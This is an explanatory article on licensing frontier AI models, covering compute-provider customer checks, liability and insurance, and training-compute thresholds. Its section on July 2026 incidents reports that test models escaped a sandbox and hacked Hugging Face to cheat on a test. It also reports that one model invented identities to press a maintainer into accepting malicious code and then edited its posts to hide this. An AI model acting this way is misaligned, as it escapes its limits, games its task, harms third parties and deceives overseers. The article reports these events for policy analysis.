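# Licensing frontier AI models and customer checks for the data centres that train them

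## What a licence is and how it differs from other duties

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get a government's permission before they train, use or release the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Supporters often also want to require companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers are and what they run. Banks already follow a similar rule, known as "know your customer" (KYC), meant to catch money laundering. As of early December 2026 the United States has no statute that requires a licence to train or release a model, although several bills before Congress would give federal officials some power over releases.

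The debate is hard to follow partly because people use "licensing" for very different things, from a form that a developer can file in an afternoon to a power to refuse permission for a model or pull it off the market.

### Frontier models and the machines that train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems learned a single task. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also tied the term to danger. They defined frontier models as those that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon.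 They chose "could" because many of the rules they had in mind apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery program that proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. Such systems would need their own rules. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested the amount of computing used in training as a first way to identify the relevant models.

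A model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, which can take several months, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model can write a program or pass an exam. The developer's own staff then usually work with the model for a period before release, and some models may never be released. To release a model, the developer either keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and lets people use the model through a website or another company's software, or it publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them (an open-weight model).

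Training at this scale needs many specialised chips in one place, wired together to act as a single machine. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint of May 2023, describes an early example, the supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. When it was announced in 2020, it had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and each server could exchange 400 gigabits of data per second with the rest. Developers have since built far larger clusters. Running a finished model also takes many chips, but these can sit in ordinary advanced data centres in several countries. A large training run therefore happens at a known site whose owner a regulator can find.

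That owner is often not the AI developer. Microsoft, for example, built the Iowa machine for OpenAI's exclusive use, but OpenAI did not own it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) notes that some AI companies own their hardware, while many rent it from, or form partnerships with, firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A firm that runs data centres and rents out their computing power is called a compute provider, and a licensing law can address it separately from the company that designs the model.

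### A ladder of duties

Governments can place substantial duties on a developer without requiring a licence. The table lists the main duties from weakest to strongest and shows what happens under each if the regulator never responds.

| Duty | What the developer must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the government its name and basic facts about its models | Work continues |
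| Notification | Report a set event, such as the start of a large training run | Work continues, at once or after a waiting period |
| Published safety plan | State which dangers it looks for and how it guards against them, and publish the plan | Work continues |
| Outside audit | Let independent experts check that it keeps to its plan or to the law | Work continues |
| Compulsory testing | Test each model for dangerous abilities, or hand it over for testing | Work continues after the tests, unless the law sets a pass mark and the model misses it |
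| Emergency halt | Stop training, or withdraw a model, when the government orders it | Work continues, because there is no order |
| Licence | Obtain permission first | Work may not begin |

The order is rough, because a heavy fine for breaking a published plan may worry a company more than a test it expects to pass.

American states have so far imposed duties that fall between the lightest and the strictest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that published safety plans had become the common core of frontier AI laws, with California and New York among the states that require them. Illinois went further and required outside audits. A 2024 California bill included an emergency halt, a "kill switch" provision for the full shutdown of models that passed certain risk thresholds, but the governor vetoed the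 bill, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the provision. The idea has since returned in Congress, where a July 2026 House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

A licence usually includes the lower duties as conditions for getting or keeping permission, so arguments for those duties are often confused with arguments for a licence. The need to test models, for example, supports a testing requirement, but a legislature could require every test and still let developers release their models without approval. An argument for the licence itself has to justify making developers wait for permission.

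### What the regulator's silence means

A licence differs from every other duty in that the developer may not proceed if the regulator does not respond. Under the other duties, a developer that has done what the law requires may go ahead until someone with authority stops it.

A hypothetical statute requires a developer to notify an agency 30 days before releasing a frontier model. The developer files on 1 March, but the agency is short of staff and nobody opens the file. The developer can still lawfully release the model on 31 March. This is a notification duty with a waiting period, even if the agency had planned to read the file closely. If the 30 days instead began only when the agency certified that the file was complete, the statute would be a licensing law, regardless of its title, because the agency could block the release indefinitely by leaving the file unopened.

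In another invented statute, the regulator has 60 days to object to a release but need not approve it. If it does not object, the developer can release the model. This is a veto, and it fails the test for a licence. The distinction matters for every model that draws no objection, and it determines who has to do the work. It may matter little to a developer whose model does draw an objection, since it cannot release either way. A regulator with a veto must identify the dangerous model, assemble its reasons and act before the deadline. Under a licence, the developer must make its case and the regulator can wait. An overstretched agency therefore lets models through under a veto but holds them up under a licence. A law that treats silence after a fixed period as consent also creates a veto, even if it uses the word "licence" throughout.

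*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. Such a power is a veto or a halt order, not a licence, unless the text also requires companies to wait for approval.

The test concerns a rule's form, not its severity. An agency that grants every application within a day still runs a licensing regime, while an agency that uses a veto aggressively could stop far more models.

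Licensing can also arise de facto, when companies wait for government consent although no law requires them to. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model for a time and effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, called the result a de facto licensing scheme. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, made the same charge against the "voluntary" framework that followed in August. Legally, a company could still proceed if the government said nothing, but a company that expects retaliation will not treat silence as permission. A robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models, however, would almost certainly require a new act of Congress, according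 to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

### Where a licence applies, and to what

A licence can be required before training, internal use or release. Licensing before release is the familiar form. A drug company, for example, may develop a compound freely, within limits, but may not sell it until it has been properly tested. Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar deployment licence for AI.

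They doubt, however, that a licence at release would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal the weights, or an insider can leak them, as soon as they exist. Developers also have hired testers and their own staff use models before any formal release, and a company might keep a model in-house permanently and sell only what the model invents. Requiring permission before internal use would cover such a company, which a rule at release would not, but the weights could still be stolen before that point. Only permission before training covers the whole period, but the regulator must then decide about a model that nobody can yet examine, and can judge little beyond the developer's security and its plans for assessing risk.

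Governments require permission to develop a product less often than permission to sell one, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for tests. Most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they don't plan to sell anything.

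A regime can also spread its checks from before training until after release. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design of this kind, which it calls approval regulation. The first step is to establish whether a project is at the frontier. If it is, the regulator and the developer prepare for a safe and secure training run. During the run, the regulator draws up the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. The regulator then decides whether to approve the model. An approved model may operate only in a specified setting and is monitored for as long as it is in use. The paper lists weaknesses in its own design, including that the regulator may be unable to specify conditions that are both attainable and comprehensive.

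Smith divides the process a little differently, into hardware, training and deployment, which brings in the compute provider. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The number of licences could vary. A single licence granted before development could carry conditions that last through release. Or the law could require a licence only for release but refuse it to any developer that had trained the model carelessly. This would give developers a reason to take care during training, but a refusal would come too late if the weights had already been stolen or leaked.

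A licence must also apply to either the model or the company. Drug law licenses the product, so a firm with ten approved drugs still needs approval for the eleventh. European Union banking law licenses the firm, so an authorised bank can make loans without seeking approval for each one. Supervisors can withdraw the authorisation if the bank misbehaves. For AI, licensing each model focuses the regulator on the thing that might do harm, but someone must then decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one. Licensing the company avoids that question, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and a regulator may hesitate to use the main sanction, closing the business, because it is so drastic.

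### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee six months after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission licenses them, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a licence too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Asked later for concrete reforms, he proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape.

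The other witnesses disagreed about licensing. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any product reached a hundred million people, and a power to recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. On licences, she would go no further than "some of them potentially, yes". Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman narrowed the proposal considerably in his reply to her, saying that the licence was meant for the far more powerful systems to come and that today's models did not need it.

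Nine days later Microsoft endorsed the call and proposed licensing data centres as well. Its blueprint recommended a new regulator and licences to develop and deploy "highly capable" models. The conditions would include advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by internal and external experts, and monitoring after release. Microsoft argued that enforcement had to include data centres, whose operators would need their own licences covering cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps compliance with export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud" on which their models ran. In sensitive cases, operators would have to know the customers who used a model, and they might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft was a leading compute provider and OpenAI's partner, so it would expect to hold both kinds of licence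 under its own proposal. It also said that smaller developers should be able to choose among several licensed providers or qualify with their own infrastructure.

The think tank Brookings soon replied that licensing alone was not the answer. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, including several from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote that licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of that time.

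Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman, announced a bipartisan licensing framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The framework covered much more than Altman's proposal. It named GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a covered model, and it included systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, whether or not they were near the frontier. It did not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, or specify what a company would be barred from doing while its application was pending,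 which is the point that defines a licence.

In April 2024 Senator King's office announced a narrower plan from four other senators in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The plan called for federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment for frontier models only. By then the industry's enthusiasm was fading. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune noted how much his testimony had changed in two years. He now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

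## The argument for requiring permission in advance

Industry support for licensing has come and gone, but the reasoning behind it has changed little since 2023. It rests on five premises:

1. Some frontier models can cause severe harm.
2. The harm is hard to undo once a developer has released the model, a thief has copied it, or it is running inside a company.
3. Developers' own incentives, the threat of lawsuits and voluntary promises do not prevent the harm.
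4. A regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones in time to act.
5. The review costs less than the harm it prevents.

If any one of them fails, the case for a licence fails too, though the case for a weaker duty may survive. For example, a government that could always repair the damage would need only the power to halt a model after something went wrong.

Anderljung and colleagues, who first set out the argument, started from three problems that in their view distinguish frontier models from most other software. One is the unexpected capabilities problem, which is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly, and nobody can test for every skill. Users also discover abilities after release.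 For example, they found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

The deployment safety problem is that a developer that knows about a dangerous ability still cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Users keep finding wordings that get round a model's refusals, and a model needs the same skill to write propaganda as to write a company's newsletter. The proliferation problem is that far more people can misuse a frontier model than could ever build one, because training a model costs an enormous amount and running it costs little.

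Anderljung and colleagues made their case for a licence conditional on models becoming more dangerous than those of 2023.

### Severe harm and the incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 are the best public evidence that models have since become more dangerous, at least at hacking.

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability, and it confined them to a closed environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. To cheat on the test, they broke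 into Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials found on the open internet and further flaws in the company's systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder, a news site, put the attack at roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise of 122 runs in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.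 It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A sceptic can fairly object that both tests ran without the usual filters and that, in some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But the model also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. AISI could not establish when the model understood that its targets were real. Anthropic reviewed real-world incidents involving its own models and found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and also showed "recklessness" in pursuit of a task.

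The damage was also not severe by the standards that legislators are considering. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The published accounts of the two incidents describe nothing close to that. Anderljung and colleagues also count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. That condition matters here because human criminals break into companies too.

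The objection about filters is weaker than it looks, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have no reason to run the developer's filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic already offers Mythos 5 to some customers, by invitation and for defensive security work, without the filters built into its general-release counterpart. OpenAI had closed off its models' internet access, but they got out anyway. Concern about what models can do has since spread to encryption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

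The premise therefore holds as a claim about ability, because models can now breach a real company's defences without a person directing each step. They could plausibly do a billion dollars of damage, though this is an inference from that ability. The July incidents are not evidence either way about biological weapons, which worried Anderljung and colleagues at least as much as cyberattacks did.

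### Hosted models and downloaded weights

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It could do this because it controlled the machines that held the model. A developer that hosts a model can also add a filter overnight, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat a light risk assessment every three months or so, and keep the legal and technical means to withdraw a model at short notice.

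None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Meta could publish a safer version, but anyone with a copy of the old one could keep using it.

A law could treat hosted access and the release of weights differently. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists them, along with training, as separate points at which a government might require approval. A power to halt the model may be enough for hosted access. But a halt order is too late once weights are released, so the government has to decide beforehand, through either a licence or a veto with a deadline.

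The July timeline complicates this division, because an off switch is useful only to someone who knows it is needed. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the test environment, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that the package software was thoroughly compromised and took it offline, but the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day the models were on the public internet. OpenAI could have switched them off at any point, but it noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the breach of Hugging Face had ended. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

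A licence for release would not have covered the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a regime that would have. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The case would include details of information security and plans for testing. An official reading it probably would not have spotted an unknown flaw in another company's software, but might at least have asked who could stop a test and on what signal.

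A different objection is that blocking a release achieves little if someone else soon publishes an equally capable model. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. In one case, Google's DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. A refusal therefore gains time, which can still be valuable. Security researchers routinely keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor can fix it, and a government could use a delay in the same way.

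Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to counter the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A release still cannot be reversed, but refusing one can deprive defenders of a useful tool.

### Lawsuits, insurance and promises

Developers already have reasons to be careful, because a disaster would drive away customers and staff and damage their reputation. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why these reasons may not be enough. Companies are racing for market share, and safety research costs money up front while also benefiting rivals who did not pay for it. One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that takes the risk suffers only part of that damage. Young firms also tend to be overconfident.

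Critics think commercial interests influence even Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer. Its draft bill leaked in October 2026, and Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it read as if business interests had won out over safety. The company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

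The law can strengthen these incentives without any licence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. This is attractive because nobody has to predict the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated reviews cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that the law should focus more on compensation afterwards. *Acting with AI* (2026) finds that strict liability fits best when an AI system works like an ordinary tool and a defect causes the injury, and less well when the harm results from a long exchange in which a person and an AI system shared the decisions. US Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, a proposal of this general kind, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

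*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), set out the standard way to choose between lawsuits and rules in advance. It compares four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, knowledge and running costs favour liability, because developers know far more about their models than any official does and courts have work to do only when harm occurs. The other two factors favour rules in advance, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed a developer's assets, and victims may never trace an attack to a particular model, especially one that a stranger downloaded and modified.

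An invented example shows how much the ability to pay matters. A developer with assets of $20 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $500 million. A $200 million precaution would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected harm to $50 million. That reduction of $450 million is worth more to society than the precaution costs, so the developer ought to take it.

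The developer, however, cannot lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its expected loss is $20 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. It would be spending $200 million to save $18 million. Stricter liability would not change this, since the example already assumes that the company pays out everything it owns. Insurance covering another $20 billion would only double the saving, to $36 million, even if the insurer passed on its full share of the saving through a lower premium. Liability alone would make the precaution worthwhile only for a company with about $222 billion to lose.

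Some companies are that large. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, tested developers against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if they raised more money from investors. Both have grown enormously since he wrote. To his own surprise, he decided that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, and that the race for market share and the other distortions mattered more. But he based his figure on what insurers could bear, not on how large a disaster might be. Most developers could not pay $500 billion, and no payment could compensate for a catastrophe that threatened human survival.

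Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few leading developers, which could not insure themselves through subsidiaries. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its clients, charge more for risky conduct and fund safety research. Trout acknowledges that the record in other industries is mixed. Insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged clients to comply only superficially. If the insurer were free to refuse cover, a developer could not proceed without its consent. This would in effect be a licence, and the insurer would find the model as hard to judge as a regulator would.

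Economists regard lawsuits and advance rules as compatible. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that neither is necessarily better and that society generally gains by using both. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) reaches a similar result from the premise that courts make mistakes and that the fear of a wrong verdict discourages useful innovation. A government can therefore encourage innovation by setting safety standards in advance and shielding firms that meet them from some or all liability.

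Transparency is the remaining alternative, but so far much of it depends on what companies choose to disclose. After the July breach, OpenAI invited in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three of their staff spent a total of six days on its premises, unpaid. According to Redwood Research, they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed alert of 27 June, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. OpenAI disclosed the missed alert itself, in its technical report. A compulsory reporting rule would not necessarily reveal more. The one in the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, exempts incidents in structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

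In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for a licence. The weakness of voluntary promises is a reason to make duties compulsory, but to justify a licence, supporters must rely on the difficulty of undoing harm. That difficulty is greatest for published weights and models at risk of theft.

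### The regulator's side of the argument

The two remaining premises concern the review itself, and neither follows from the danger of the models. They need evidence of their own.

The claim that a regulator can identify dangerous models in time depends on reliable tests, and it is hard to reconcile with the unexpected capabilities problem. If some abilities become apparent only after millions of people have used a model, an official who examines it before release will miss them, just as the developer did. AISI, which has more practice at such examinations than most governments, wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what Mythos 5 did.

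Anderljung and colleagues warned that hasty rules could lock in poor requirements, burden safety research and strengthen the largest companies. In the invented example, the precaution saves $450 million and costs $200 million, so a review that compelled it would be worth having only if the review's other harms, including delay to users and lost competition, amounted to less than $250 million per model. That result depends on the assumed chance of disaster. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 to begin with, and the precaution again cut it tenfold, the saving would be $45 million, less than the $200 million the precaution costs.

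## Thresholds set by training compute

Reviewing a model takes time and money even if the model turns out to be harmless, so a licensing law needs a way to pick out the few models worth reviewing. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators write thresholds as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

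### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers feed text to a model in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

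training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts towards training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above a legal threshold.

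An official can check the result against the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Multiplying this weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives an upper limit for the whole run. The true figure is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

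### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks specific to the most advanced models. This threshold is a proxy for the underlying test, which is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and test and secure the model, but does not have to wait for permission.

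President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used the same threshold in their frontier AI laws, and several federal bills use it too.

Llama 3 70B falls below both thresholds, though it would have reached the European one if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times the European threshold but well short of the American one. The European Commission also uses a third, much lower threshold, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. When it published that figure in July 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that at least 201 models were already above it.

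### Why regulators like the measure

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve attention. Its main advantage is that the developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, because a run that will occupy tens of thousands of chips needs careful planning. A licence for training could hardly work without a measure available that early.

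Training compute is easy to estimate, and a compute provider can confirm how many chips ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or its data. A threshold based on compute is also hard to cheat. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model.

A high enough compute threshold excludes most small developers without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing power for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. Actual costs were higher, because the estimates used an optimistic rental price and left out staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on a single run.

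Supporters could also argue that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written when GPT-4 was current, observed that the leading language models had consistently been the ones that used the most.

A compute threshold needs a reporting duty, because training compute is hard to check without the power to demand the developer's figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, has to estimate the training compute of many of them from test scores because the developers disclose too little. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out.

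### Better methods and smaller models

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published the first full critique of the approach, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. She pointed out that neither the European nor the American threshold came with a justification, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, increase with model size far below either threshold. At the time, no released model met the American threshold. Hooker concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

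Much of Hooker's evidence concerned small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because the laws set thresholds in operations, not parameters, and the smaller model learned from much more text. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon, with 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24. The better model still needed only a fifth of the compute, but both were far below the legal thresholds.

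DeepSeek's models are a more awkward case for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In January 2025 the company released R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably trained with more compute than the threshold, but the initial training of DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold amount.

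A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as better training methods and cleaner data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Developers could then build models as dangerous as those a 10^26 FLOP threshold covers today without coming under the law.

One possible correction is to count "effective compute", which treats better training methods as if the developer had used more operations. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use or when to apply it, and a developer might have to reveal trade secrets to prove the result.

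They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for potential harm. It tracks how well a model predicts text, which tracks what the model can do, which tracks the harm it might cause, but each of these relationships is loose. They think Hooker misread the purpose of the thresholds, which is to select models for a closer look. Tests of what each model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs.

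When a training-compute threshold determines which models must be tested, the tests can correct only one kind of error. They can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that stays below it.

How much it matters if a threshold covers harmless models depends on the duty attached to it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registration, where a mistake means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Rules that prevent a company from releasing a model need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and criteria that can change. But until government agencies can evaluate models well, the paper argues, a compute or cost threshold may be the only workable proxy. Under a licence, a harmless model above the threshold has to wait for approval, so crude selection does much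 more harm than it does under registration.

### Distillation

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can be nearly as capable as the large one with a fraction of the training compute.

Suppose a developer uses a 500-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on that text. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. But generating the text took two operations per parameter per token, or 10^25 FLOP. The small model therefore exceeds the threshold only if the law counts the compute used to generate its training data.

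The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, support the wider count by listing "synthetic data generation" among the activities to include. A company can calculate this total when it owns both the model that generates the data and the model trained on it. A company that pays for access to a rival's model and trains on its answers may not know that model's size, which it needs for the calculation.

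*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, adds that a distilled model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may still be classified as a systemic-risk model, because the EU AI Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other technical tools. The 2023 US executive order provided no such alternative to its compute threshold.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

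The formula covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, including through reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attempts at problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended excluding this later training because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone adjusted a model. But they acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

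The advice is outdated because developers have since made reinforcement learning a major part of training. The European recital includes fine-tuning and similar work before release, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run. A model can therefore cross California's threshold after pre-training has ended.

Computation at run time is harder to count towards a threshold because it happens after training, when someone uses the model. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimated on the evidence then available that ten times as much computation at run time often helped as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. As a rule of thumb, Ord treated each tenfold increase at run time as equivalent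 to about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 orders of magnitude).

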